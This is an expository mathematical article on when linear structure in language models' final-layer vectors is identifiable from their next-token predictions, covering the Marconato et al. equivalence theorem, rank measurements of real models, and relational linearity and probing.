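# Identifiability of Linear Properties in Next-Token Language Models

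## Next-token predictors and the puzzle of shared linear structure

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and most current ones do so one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far (the context), the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To write a reply, the software samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

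To get from the text to the probabilities, the network computes vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, layer by layer. Researchers often find that these vectors encode properties of the text linearly. For example, a concept such as grammatical gender corresponds to a direction, and a weighted sum of the coordinates can tell French from Spanish. Separately trained models show much the same structure. Identifiability, a notion from statistics, is relevant to why this happens, because it concerns which features of a model's internals follow from its predictions and which could have been different without changing any prediction.

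### From vectors to probabilities

The last step of a language model's computation fits on one line. For a context s, the network produces a vector f(s) with d coordinates, the *embedding* of the context. (Engineers also use the word for the vectors at the input end of the network; here it means the final-layer vector.) The output layer holds a vector of the same length for every token y, its *unembedding* g(y). The inner product f(s)·g(y), which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, gives the token a score, or logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total Z(s), so that the probabilities sum to one:

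p(y | s) = exp(f(s)·g(y)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_y′ exp(f(s)·g(y′)).

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) treats a next-token predictor as a pair of functions (f, g), and only the dimension d limits which distributions it can express. The internal structure of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly every current language model, is all part of f, and the paper ignores it.

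Real transformers often add a bias term that the formula lacks. In a GPT-style model, the output layer multiplies h(s), the final vector at the last token of the context, by a matrix with one row w_y per token, then adds a separate constant b_y for each token. The score is therefore w_y·h(s) + b_y. The formula can include the bias if each vector gets one extra coordinate, so that f(s) = (1, h(s)) and g(y) = (b_y, w_y). Their inner product is b_y + w_y·h(s), which is the same score. Marconato and colleagues work this through for GPT-J, an open model, following an earlier derivation by Roeder, Metz and Kingma.

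The normaliser Z(s) is awkward because it involves the whole vocabulary. It disappears when one compares two tokens in the same context. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, their *log-odds*, is

log [p(y₁ | s) / p(y₀ | s)] = f(s)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

We fix one token y₀ as the *pivot* and write g₀(y) for g(y) − g(y₀). The numbers f(s)·g₀(y) carry the same information as the probabilities, since exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives p(y | s). Subtracting the pivot also removes a harmless ambiguity, because adding the same vector to every unembedding changes all the scores in a context by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

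Any model of this form therefore has some linearity built in, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are a linear function of the embedding. But the architecture does not guarantee that the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between those for "woman" and "man", or that a linear function can separate true statements from false ones.

### Equal predictions from different vectors

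Training adjusts a model to maximise the average log-probability it gives to each next token in the training text. This objective depends on f and g only through the probabilities. Two models that give every token the same probability in every context are *distribution-equivalent*, and they score equally well on any text, even if their vectors differ.

Such models are easy to construct. Suppose a model has two dimensions, a context with embedding (1, 2), and a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" with unembedding (0, 1) and "no" with unembedding (1, 0). The scores are 2 and 1, which gives "yes" a probability of about 0.73. The matrix S with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) maps the embedding to (3, 2). The inverse transpose of S, which has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), leaves the unembedding of "yes" at (0, 1) and moves that of "no" to (1, −1). With these new vectors, the scores are still 2 and 1, so the probabilities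 are unchanged, although the angle between the two unembeddings has increased from 90 to 135 degrees.

The same thing happens with any invertible matrix S and any number of contexts and tokens, because the two changes cancel inside the inner product:

(S f(s))·((S⁻¹)ᵀ g(y)) = f(s)ᵀ Sᵀ (S⁻¹)ᵀ g(y) = f(s)·g(y).

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) therefore warned in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that, although interpretability researchers often compare concept directions by the angle between them, training gives no reason to prefer one set of angles over another.

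Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the distribution determines it. If a model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts measurements with mean a + b, then the sum is identifiable, but a and b individually are not, however much data there is. Identifiability results usually allow for this kind of ambiguity with an equivalence relation ~. A class of models is identifiable up to ~ if p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′, so parameters that yield the same distribution can differ only in ways that ~ permits. For next-token predictors, the log-odds are identifiable by definition, but the individual vectors are not.

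Equivalent models can differ by more than multiplication by a matrix, which keeps straight lines straight and so would, on its own, preserve most linear structure. For example, if every context vector gains one coordinate and every token vector has a zero in that position, the new coordinate doesn't affect the output. It can therefore hold anything, such as the square of the context's length or random noise. Marconato and colleagues prove a theorem that states exactly how much equivalent models can differ in each of these two ways.

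### Linear structure in trained models

The oldest observations of linear structure concern differences between word vectors. In models of the early 2010s, the difference between "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so one could answer analogy questions by adding and subtracting vectors. Accuracy depended on the questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached a reported 75% on analogy questions but fell below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark.

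Park and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the unembeddings of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested 27 concepts: 22 from BATS, four language pairs, and the contrast between common and rare synonyms. For each concept, they collected word pairs that differ only in that respect, averaged the differences to get a direction, and checked whether the difference for a pair left out of the average pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, these differences matched the direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

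More surprisingly, the directions also worked on contexts. Park and colleagues built a French-to-Spanish direction from word pairs alone, and it separated the embeddings of French Wikipedia passages from those of Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not. They then used the male-to-female pairs to derive a *steering vector*, which is added to the model's internal state to change its output. For the prompt "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of this vector made "queen" the most likely continuation and pushed "king" out of the top five.

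*Linear probes* provide a second body of evidence. A researcher freezes the model, records its vectors on many inputs, and fits a linear classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input from the vector. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used probes to predict whether simple statements were true from the vectors of LLaMA-2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the layer 15 vector at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy in both the 13- and the 70-billion-parameter models.

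Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to test whether such a probe detects truth or only plausible text. For example, "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false. On some datasets of this kind, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones, so plausibility alone cannot explain what the truth probe detects. However, the experiments covered only one family of models and could not distinguish truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed".

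The clearest example comes from a toy model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. A non-linear probe recovered the position of the discs from the network's vectors, but linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, re-examined the same eight-layer network and found that the earlier linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. A linear probe trained to classify each square as black, white or empty levels off at about 75% accuracy. When the labels are instead mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move, accuracy rises from 90.9% at the first layer probed to 99.6% at the seventh. The two labellings hold the same information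 if one knows whose turn it is, but the mapping between them flips with every move, so no single linear function can convert one to the other.

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate, and a linear probe on a randomly initialised network gets about 35%. Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by adding probe directions to its vectors. When they flipped a disc's colour this way, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors when checked against the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

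Some probing results deserve more confidence than others. The network computes its vectors from the text, so a probe can score well on a property that is easy to predict from the wording alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input achieve without the network. Garg made this comparison for four influential studies, on geography, Othello, truth and the demographics of users. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

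Researchers have reported many other linear representations. Lee and colleagues list the sentiment of film reviews (GPT-2 and Pythia), the latitude and longitude of places (LLaMA-2 and Pythia), political leaning (LLaMA-2, Mistral and Vicuna), and refusal, sycophancy and hallucination (Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA-2). They also list exceptions, such as the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. The general idea is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers that used this phrase up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The earliest is a 1976 cognitive science paper about how people picture numbers on a line.

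The phrase covers several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats four hypotheses as separate because they involve different mathematical objects: a constant difference between word vectors, a property that a probe can read out, a sum of feature directions, and a feature that occupies a subspace. The paper also requires that a quantity be assigned to the parameters, not the function, if it changes when one rewrites the parameters without changing what the network computes. The example with the matrix S fits this requirement.

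### Agreement between separately trained models

To test whether two models share linear structure, researchers can check whether a direction learned in one works in the other. Finding a truth direction in each model separately is not enough to show this. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted linear maps between the internal vectors of models from the same family. A probe trained on the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia was about as accurate on vectors mapped down from the 160-million-parameter version as a probe trained on the larger model itself.

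Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested transfer between model families, using Llama-3.1-8B (layer 14 of 32), Qwen3.5-9B (layer 14 of 32) and Gemma-3-12B (layer 21 of 48). They fitted a map between each pair of models on neutral sentences, without labels for truthfulness or sentiment, and used it to transfer probes for those two concepts. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one, where chance is one half. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. In 11 of 12 cases, steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did. These results are good evidence that the models encode the two concepts along corresponding directions, at least for reading them out, but weaker evidence that the models use those directions in the same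 way.

This agreement is odd given the algebra. The training objective depends only on probabilities, and many arrangements of vectors give the same probabilities, including some with arbitrary non-linear distortions. Yet researchers find directions in one model after another. Marconato and colleagues ask whether a linear property of one model must hold in every model with the same next-token distribution, a question that has a definite answer.

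If any two models that make the same predictions must either both have a property or both lack it, the remaining question is why a model of human text should have it. If some equally good predictor lacks the property, the architecture or the training method must help explain why it appears so regularly.

Applying either answer to real models takes some care. Llama, Qwen and Gemma have different vocabularies and learned from different text, so no two of them are exactly distribution-equivalent. The formula for p(y | s) also describes only the final vectors. Park and colleagues worked with those, but the truth probes and the transfer experiments between models used vectors from well before the end of the network, where probes tend to do best. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that truth probes peak in the middle layers in every model and dataset tested, and Lee and colleagues list the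 reason for this pattern as an open problem.

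## Distribution-equivalent models

Two distribution-equivalent models have the same log-odds in every context. Marconato and colleagues worked out exactly what this implies about the models' vectors. In each model, one part of the vectors affects the predictions, and an invertible matrix maps this part of one model to the corresponding part of the other. The rest of the vectors need not be related in this way. The easiest way to define the part that affects the predictions is with a table.

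### The table of log-odds

Imagine a table with one row for every context and one column for every token except the pivot y₀. The entry in row s and column y is the log-odds of y over the pivot, f(s)·g₀(y). The table has endlessly many rows, since a context can have any length, and it holds everything there is to know about the model's predictions. If we stack the embeddings as the rows of a matrix F, and the pivot-subtracted unembeddings as the rows of a matrix G, the table is the product

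L = F Gᵀ.

The *rank* of a matrix is the maximum number of linearly independent rows. Both F and G have d columns, so the rank of L is at most d. This is a strong constraint when the vocabulary is much larger than d. In a model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, each row of L has 49,999 entries, but every row is a weighted sum of the same 768 or fewer rows.

The rank can also be smaller than d. Marconato and colleagues call this number the *effective complexity* of the model (they define it as the dimension of a subspace, described below, which equals the rank). Distribution-equivalent models have the same table, so they have the same effective complexity even if one uses vectors of length 1,000 and the other uses vectors of length 5,000. Changing the pivot doesn't change the rank, because it only subtracts one column from the others. Since any table of rank k factors into vectors of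 length k, the effective complexity is also the smallest dimension in which some model could represent the distribution.

### A model with a dimension to spare

Marconato and colleagues give an example with two dimensions and three tokens, whose unembeddings are

g(y₀) = (1, 0), g(y₁) = (1, 1), g(y₂) = (1, −1).

Suppose a context has the embedding (3, 1). The scores of the three tokens are 3, 4 and 2, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If we change the embedding to (−50, 1), the scores become −50, −49 and −51, and the probabilities stay the same. The first coordinate adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels in the softmax.

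After subtracting the pivot, the vectors g₀(y₁) = (0, 1) and g₀(y₂) = (0, −1) both have a zero in the first position, so an embedding (a, b) produces the log-odds b and −b. Every row of the table is a multiple of (1, −1), so the effective complexity is 1 although the model has two dimensions.

A second model can therefore keep the same unembeddings and put any values in the first coordinate of its embeddings. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to that coordinate. A simpler distortion starts with three contexts whose embeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), where (1, 1) is the midpoint of the other two. Replacing each first coordinate with the square of the second coordinate gives (0, 0), (1, 1) and (4, 2). The predictions are unchanged, but the midpoint of (0, 0) and (4, 2) is (2, 1), not (1, 1). Multiplying by a matrix always sends midpoints to midpoints, so no matrix can turn the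 original embeddings into the distorted ones.

One can also drop the useless coordinate. A one-dimensional model with embedding b and unembeddings 0, 1 and −1 has the same distribution again.

### The effective subspaces

In this example, the useless direction is a coordinate axis. In general, there can be many useless directions, and they can point anywhere, so Marconato and colleagues define the useful part of the vectors with *orthogonal projectors*. The orthogonal projector onto a subspace is the matrix that sends each vector to the nearest point in that subspace. It leaves vectors in the subspace unchanged and sends vectors perpendicular to it to zero.

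Let 𝓕 be the span of all the embeddings f(s), that is, the set of all their weighted sums, and let 𝓖 be the span of all the vectors g₀(y). Since P_𝓕 leaves every embedding unchanged and P_𝓖 does the same for every g₀(y), we can insert both projectors into the log-odds for free:

f(s)·g₀(y) = f(s)ᵀ P_𝓕 P_𝓖 g₀(y).

Each projector does nothing here on its own side, but their product sends to zero any direction in which an embedding and an unembedding cannot interact. The *effective subspaces* are

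𝓜 = Im(P_𝓕 P_𝓖) and 𝓝 = ker(P_𝓕 P_𝓖)^⊥.

Here Im is the set of vectors that the matrix can output, ker is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and ⊥ denotes all vectors perpendicular to that set. 𝓜 is the orthogonal projection of 𝓖 onto 𝓕, and 𝓝 is the orthogonal projection of 𝓕 onto 𝓖. Both have dimension equal to the rank of the table L.

The reason for these definitions is the identity

f(s)·g₀(y) = (P_𝓜 f(s))·(P_𝓝 g₀(y)).

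It holds because the part of f(s) that P_𝓜 removes is perpendicular to every g₀(y), and the part of g₀(y) that P_𝓝 removes is perpendicular to every embedding. This also gives the dimension of 𝓜, which is the dimension of 𝓕 minus the dimension of 𝓕 ∩ 𝓖^⊥, the subspace of 𝓕 perpendicular to all the unembedding differences. In the three-token example, with embeddings that fill the plane, 𝓕 has two dimensions and one of them is perpendicular to 𝓖, so 𝓜 has one dimension.

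Marconato and colleagues illustrate the definitions in three dimensions, with perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃. The embeddings span e₁ and e₂, and the unembedding differences span e₁ and e₃. The projectors are then

P_𝓕 = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ and P_𝓖 = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ.

(In the paper's P_𝓖, e₂e₂ᵀ is a misprint for e₁e₁ᵀ.) Their product is e₁e₁ᵀ, so 𝓜 and 𝓝 are both the line along e₁, the only direction the two spans share.

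The effective part is the overlap of 𝓕 and 𝓖 only if the projectors commute, meaning that P_𝓕P_𝓖 = P_𝓖P_𝓕. Suppose instead that every embedding in the plane has the form (a, 0) and every unembedding difference has the form (b, b). The horizontal axis and the diagonal meet only at the origin, yet the log-odds are ab, which is generally not zero. Here 𝓜 is the horizontal axis and 𝓝 is the diagonal. Because the two can differ, the theorem needs two subspaces per model, one for embeddings and one for unembedding differences.

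### The theorem

Let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be two next-token predictors with the same vocabulary, whose vectors have d and d′ coordinates, and mark everything that belongs to the second model with a prime. The models are *extended-linearly equivalent* if 𝓜 and 𝓜′ have the same dimension k, and there are two matrices S and T of rank k such that, for every context s and token y,

P_𝓜′ f′(s) = S P_𝓜 f(s),

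P_𝓝′ g′₀(y) = T P_𝓝 g₀(y),

SᵀT = P_𝓜 P_𝓝.

The matrix S must be an invertible map from 𝓜 to 𝓜′, and T an invertible map from 𝓝 to 𝓝′. The condition on SᵀT ensures that their effects cancel inside the inner product, just as S and its inverse transpose cancel when S is square.

Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. Each distribution of the softmax form therefore corresponds to exactly one class of equivalent models.

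The three-token example shows how this works between models of different dimensions. To get from the two-dimensional model to the one-dimensional one, let S and T both be the 1 × 2 matrix (0 1), which picks out the second coordinate. It maps the embedding (a, b) to b, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) to 1 and −1. The product SᵀT is the projector onto the second axis, as the definition requires. These equations don't involve the first coordinate, so they don't restrict what it contains.

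One direction of the theorem takes a single line. If the models are extended-linearly equivalent, then

f′(s)·g′₀(y) = (S P_𝓜 f(s))·(T P_𝓝 g₀(y)) = f(s)ᵀ P_𝓜 SᵀT P_𝓝 g₀(y) = f(s)·g₀(y).

The log-odds agree, and the probabilities with them. The harder direction starts from equal probabilities and has to produce S and T.

### How the proof finds the two matrices

The proof begins by subtracting the pivot, which removes both models' normalisers. Equal probabilities then give

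f(s)·g₀(y) = f′(s)·g′₀(y) for every s and y.

Next, choose enough tokens for the vectors g₀(y) to span 𝓖 and for the vectors g′₀(y) to span 𝓖′. The whole vocabulary will do, but a smaller set is often enough. Stack these vectors as the rows of G and G′. The equations for a single context then combine into

G f(s) = G′ f′(s).

If G′ were square and invertible, we could multiply by its inverse and get f′(s) = G′⁻¹G f(s) straight away. In general it is not, and Marconato and colleagues use the *pseudo-inverse* G′⁺, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. For G′, this means that G′⁺G′ is the projector onto 𝓖′. Multiplying by G′⁺ therefore gives

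P_𝓖′ f′(s) = G′⁺ G f(s).

Two small changes bring this into the required form. On the right, f(s) and P_𝓜 f(s) differ only by a vector perpendicular to every row of G, so we can replace one by the other. On the left, we write f′(s) as P_𝓕′ f′(s) and multiply both sides by the pseudo-inverse of P_𝓖′P_𝓕′, which leaves the projector P_𝓜′. The result is

P_𝓜′ f′(s) = S P_𝓜 f(s), where S = (P_𝓖′P_𝓕′)⁺ G′⁺ G P_𝓜.

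The formula for S uses only token vectors and projectors, not the context s, so the same S works for every context. The linearity arises because the log-odds are linear in the embedding and there are enough tokens to solve for the embedding's effective part.

The third step shows that S is invertible. Let k and k′ be the dimensions of 𝓜 and 𝓜′, and choose enough contexts for the embeddings of the two models to span 𝓕 and 𝓕′. The projections P_𝓜′ f′(s) then span 𝓜′. Each projection is S times a vector in 𝓜, and the image of a linear map cannot have a higher dimension than its domain, so k′ ≤ k. The same argument with the models swapped gives k ≤ k′. S therefore maps 𝓜 onto a space of the same dimension, so it is invertible.

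With S in hand, the unembeddings follow. Substituting it into the log-odds of the second model gives

(P_𝓜 f(s))·(P_𝓝 g₀(y)) = (P_𝓜 f(s))·(Sᵀ P_𝓝′ g′₀(y)).

This holds for every context, and the vectors P_𝓜 f(s) span 𝓜. Two vectors that have the same inner product with everything in 𝓜 must have the same projection onto it, so

P_𝓜 P_𝓝 g₀(y) = Sᵀ P_𝓝′ g′₀(y).

Solving for the second model's unembeddings with pseudo-inverses gives T = (P_𝓜′P_𝓝′)⁺ (Sᵀ)⁺ P_𝓜P_𝓝. A dimension count like the one for S shows that T also has rank k.

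This argument doesn't require the complete table. If two models agree only on ordinary English text, we can delete the other rows, define 𝓕 from the remaining contexts, and use the same proof. We can also delete columns, which matters for models with different vocabularies. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that an equivalence restricted to the shared tokens holds under suitable conditions. If the two models have the same log-odds between all pairs of shared tokens, whatever probability they assign to the other tokens, the proof still works with 𝓖 and 𝓖′ defined from the shared tokens alone.

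### The diversity condition and the earlier theorem

A model satisfies the *diversity condition* if its embeddings span the whole d-dimensional space and its pivot-subtracted unembeddings do as well. Then 𝓕, 𝓖, 𝓜 and 𝓝 are all the whole space, so the projectors are the identity and can be dropped.

Suppose that (f, g) satisfies this condition and that (f′, g′) has the same distribution and the same dimension d. Both models have effective complexity d, so 𝓜′ and 𝓝′ are d-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, which leaves no room for anything else. All four projectors become the identity matrix, the condition SᵀT = P_𝓜P_𝓝 becomes SᵀT = I, and the theorem reduces to

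f′(s) = S f(s) and g′₀(y) = (S⁻¹)ᵀ g₀(y).

Under diversity, equivalent models of the same width can differ only by multiplication by an invertible matrix and a constant shift of all the unembeddings, so the parabola and the cosine wave are impossible.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this special case earlier, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, for a family of models that includes image classifiers, the masked language model BERT, and GPT-2. They take the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, collect d pairs of tokens whose differences g(y_A) − g(y_B) are linearly independent, and invert the resulting d × d matrix. Forming d independent differences requires at least d + 1 tokens. They consider the independence assumption mild because d + 1 vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution have linearly dependent differences with probability zero.

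The earlier theorem assumes diversity for both models. Marconato and colleagues assume it for only one, since the other inherits it through the shared effective complexity. They also weaken the condition on the embeddings. As they restate the earlier theorem, the *differences* f(s) − f(s₀) between embeddings had to span the space, while they require this only of the embeddings themselves. This matters for a model with an output bias, written as f(s) = (1, h(s)). Every embedding has a 1 in the first position, so every difference has a 0 there, and the differences can never span the space, although the embeddings still can.

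Roeder and colleagues also tested their result on trained networks. In a simulation with two-dimensional representations and 18 classes, designed to satisfy all the assumptions, two networks with different random initializations learned embeddings that were linear transformations of each other, apart from small estimation errors. For networks trained on small photographs, the linear similarity between two runs rose with the amount of data and the size of the hidden layers.

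For language, they compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each model's vectors to their main directions of variation, found the linear maps that made each pair of models' vectors correlate most strongly, and averaged the correlations over all pairs. The final-layer vectors correlated much more strongly than those from three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which concerns only the final layer, but does not test it directly. The four models differ in width and do not have the same distribution, so the theorem does not predict how strongly their vectors should correlate. It also does not predict that earlier layers should match less well.

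### The rank of real models

Whether a trained model satisfies the diversity condition can be checked numerically, and researchers have measured something very close to it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, argue that GPT-2 easily meets the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Having enough tokens is necessary but not sufficient, since 50,000 vectors can all lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

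Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the rank of the logits of six open models. A matrix's rank is the number of its non-zero *singular values*, but rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers. The team therefore sorted the singular values from largest to smallest and counted those before the largest relative drop between consecutive values.

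| Model | Width d | Measured rank of the logits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The measurements are accurate to within one or two dimensions. The only clear exception is GPT-2 Small, for which the measurement was 11 dimensions too low. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation with more precise arithmetic, they found that the model uses all 768 dimensions, but that the dozen or so smallest singular values are much smaller than the others. Those directions count in full under the theorem, although in practice they hardly affect the output.

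The table L contains differences between logits rather than the logits themselves, and taking differences can lower the rank by one. In the three-token example, the logits have rank 2 and the log-odds have rank 1. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, avoid this problem by shifting the log-probabilities to average zero in each context, which gives a table with the same rank as L. For models of known width, they too found a clear drop in the singular values at d. They also estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, but they assumed that the rank equals the width, so the estimate is not evidence for diversity.

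These results suggest that large models have few or no unused dimensions at the final layer. If so, the theorem for equal widths applies to them, and any model of the same width with exactly the same predictions would have to be a linear transformation of the original. The measurements also show that the two LLaMA models cannot be distribution-equivalent, because equivalent models have the same effective complexity and these two have ranks near 4,096 and 8,192. A wide model can match a narrow one only if it leaves the extra dimensions unused, and none of the models in the table leaves many unused.

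GPT-2 and Pythia apply LayerNorm before the output layer. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each of them, which confines the result to d − 1 dimensions. The model then rescales the coordinates and adds a constant vector, which moves the plane containing the embeddings away from the origin. The embeddings therefore span all d dimensions, but the differences between them span at most d − 1. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the average logits over all contexts, which made the d-th singular value drop in the models with LayerNorm but not in those with RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the coordinate average. The stricter diversity condition, which Nielsen and colleagues keep, therefore fails for GPT-2 if read literally, but the weaker condition of Marconato and colleagues can still hold.

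Full rank does not mean that every dimension is important. *Why do small language models underperform?* tested this by freezing trained models and fitting new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens of text. The 2024 paper reports that performance suffered noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the size of the model. A model with 4,096 dimensions can thus have a table of full rank and still owe most of its accuracy to a much smaller number of directions. (The columns of L are single tokens; *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies the larger table whose columns are longer continuations.)

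### Exact equality and the final layer

The theorem assumes that the two distributions are exactly equal, and it may not hold when they are only close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure, and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also studies this problem.

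Nor does the theorem reach earlier layers, whose vectors pass through further non-linear steps before they affect the log-odds. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend identifiability to these layers at the price of an extra assumption about the part of the network that comes after them. Suppose that two trained networks have the same outputs, and that the later part of each network stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L (here L is a number, not the table). Then the vectors at the earlier layer agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

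ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is zero and so is the error. The bound grows as they distort distances more, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this distortion is difficult to measure in practice.

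## Relational linearity, concept subspaces, probes and steering

Before asking whether equivalent models share a linear property, we have to define the property using only the vectors f(s) and g(y). The language of a text, for example, is not one of these vectors. Marconato and colleagues therefore append a *query* q, such as "Is the text written in English?", to a context s, and use the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the joined string s⌢q in place of the concept. Their definitions require no assumptions about what is true of the text or how people came to write it, and apply even when the query is a random string of characters.

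### Relational linearity

A model computes the embedding f(s) before the query q and the embedding f(s⌢q) after it, and uses the latter to choose the reply. Relational linearity means that multiplying f(s) by a matrix and adding a constant vector gives the part of f(s⌢q) that matters for the reply.

For the replies "yes" and "no", that part is one-dimensional. Their log-odds are f(s⌢q)·u, where u = g("yes") − g("no"), so only the component of f(s⌢q) along u counts. For other queries, the researcher chooses a subspace Γ of 𝓖, the span of the unembedding differences, that contains the differences between the replies of interest. The model *linearly represents* q on Γ if there are a d × d matrix A_q and a vector a_q such that, for every context s,

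P_Γ f(s⌢q) = P_Γ (A_q f(s) + a_q).

The matrix may depend on the query but not on the context. It also defines a second subspace,

Γ_q = Im(A_qᵀ P_Γ),

which is the part of f(s) that the formula uses. If the embeddings of two contexts differ only by a vector perpendicular to Γ_q, then the formula gives both contexts the same log-odds for the replies in Γ.

For an example in two dimensions, let g("yes") = (1, 1) and g("no") = (−1, 1), so that u = (2, 0) and Γ is the horizontal axis. Suppose the first coordinate of f(s⌢q) always equals the second coordinate of f(s) minus 1. Then we can take A_q to be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and a_q = (−1, 0). An English text with embedding (5, 3) has a first coordinate of 2 after the query, so the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 4 and "yes" gets 98% of the two replies' combined probability. An Italian text with embedding (5, −1) has a first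 coordinate of −2 after the query, and "yes" gets 2%. Γ_q is the vertical axis, so the information about language lies along the vertical axis before the query and along the horizontal axis after it. The second coordinate of f(s⌢q) can depend on the context in any way, because it doesn't affect the choice between these two replies.

The definition requires the equation to hold exactly for every string, including gibberish, but the replies need not be correct, so a model that mistakes Dutch for English can still satisfy it. A query like "Whatever follows reply with 42" satisfies it trivially if the reply probabilities never change with the context, since A_q can then be zero. In a model with an output bias, where f(s) = (1, h(s)), the first column of A_q can serve as the constant a_q, so a separate constant isn't needed.

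### From relational linearity to probes

Relational linear probing predicts the model's own replies to a query, whereas an ordinary linear probe predicts a label that a person has given to the text. For a query q and a set of reply tokens y₁, …, y_ℓ, the model *can be linearly probed* for q on these tokens if there are weight vectors w_i and constants b_i such that, for every context s, the softmax of the scores w_i·f(s) + b_i equals the tokens' probabilities after s⌢q, rescaled to sum to one. The probe therefore reproduces these probabilities from f(s), an embedding that the model computes without the query.

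Marconato and colleagues prove that this follows from relational linearity on Γ, provided that Γ contains all the differences g(y_i) − g(y_j). The log-odds of two replies are

(g(y_i) − g(y_j))·f(s⌢q) = (g(y_i) − g(y_j))·(A_q f(s) + a_q),

because an inner product with a vector in Γ only involves the projection onto Γ. Moving the matrix to the other side of the inner product turns the right-hand side into (w_i − w_j)·f(s) + b_i − b_j, where

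w_i = A_qᵀ g(y_i) and b_i = a_q·g(y_i).

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so these are the weights of a valid probe. In the example, w is (0, 1) for "yes" and (0, −1) for "no", and the constants are −1 and 1 respectively. The English text at (5, 3) scores 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no", which gives log-odds of 4 as before. The probe switches from "no" to "yes" where the second coordinate equals 1.

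The converse also holds if Γ is exactly the span of the differences between the replies. The log-odds then determine P_Γ f(s⌢q), and if they are all affine functions of f(s), so is the projection. Fitting a probe to the model's reply probabilities therefore directly tests relational linearity on that subspace.

### Subspaces that token differences span

Analogies such as "king" and "queen" involve no query, so Marconato and colleagues connect them to queries through differences such as g("Rome") − g("Roma"). In a given context, the inner product of this vector with f(s) is the log-odds that the next word is the English name rather than the Italian one. This number should help predict the answer to "Is the text written in English?", even when that question isn't asked.

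Formally, a model *linearly represents a subspace* Γ′ relative to q if, for every pair of tokens whose difference g(y_j) − g(y_i) lies in Γ′, there is a vector γ in 𝓖 such that, for every context s,

(g(y_j) − g(y_i))·f(s) = γ·(f(s⌢q) − a_q).

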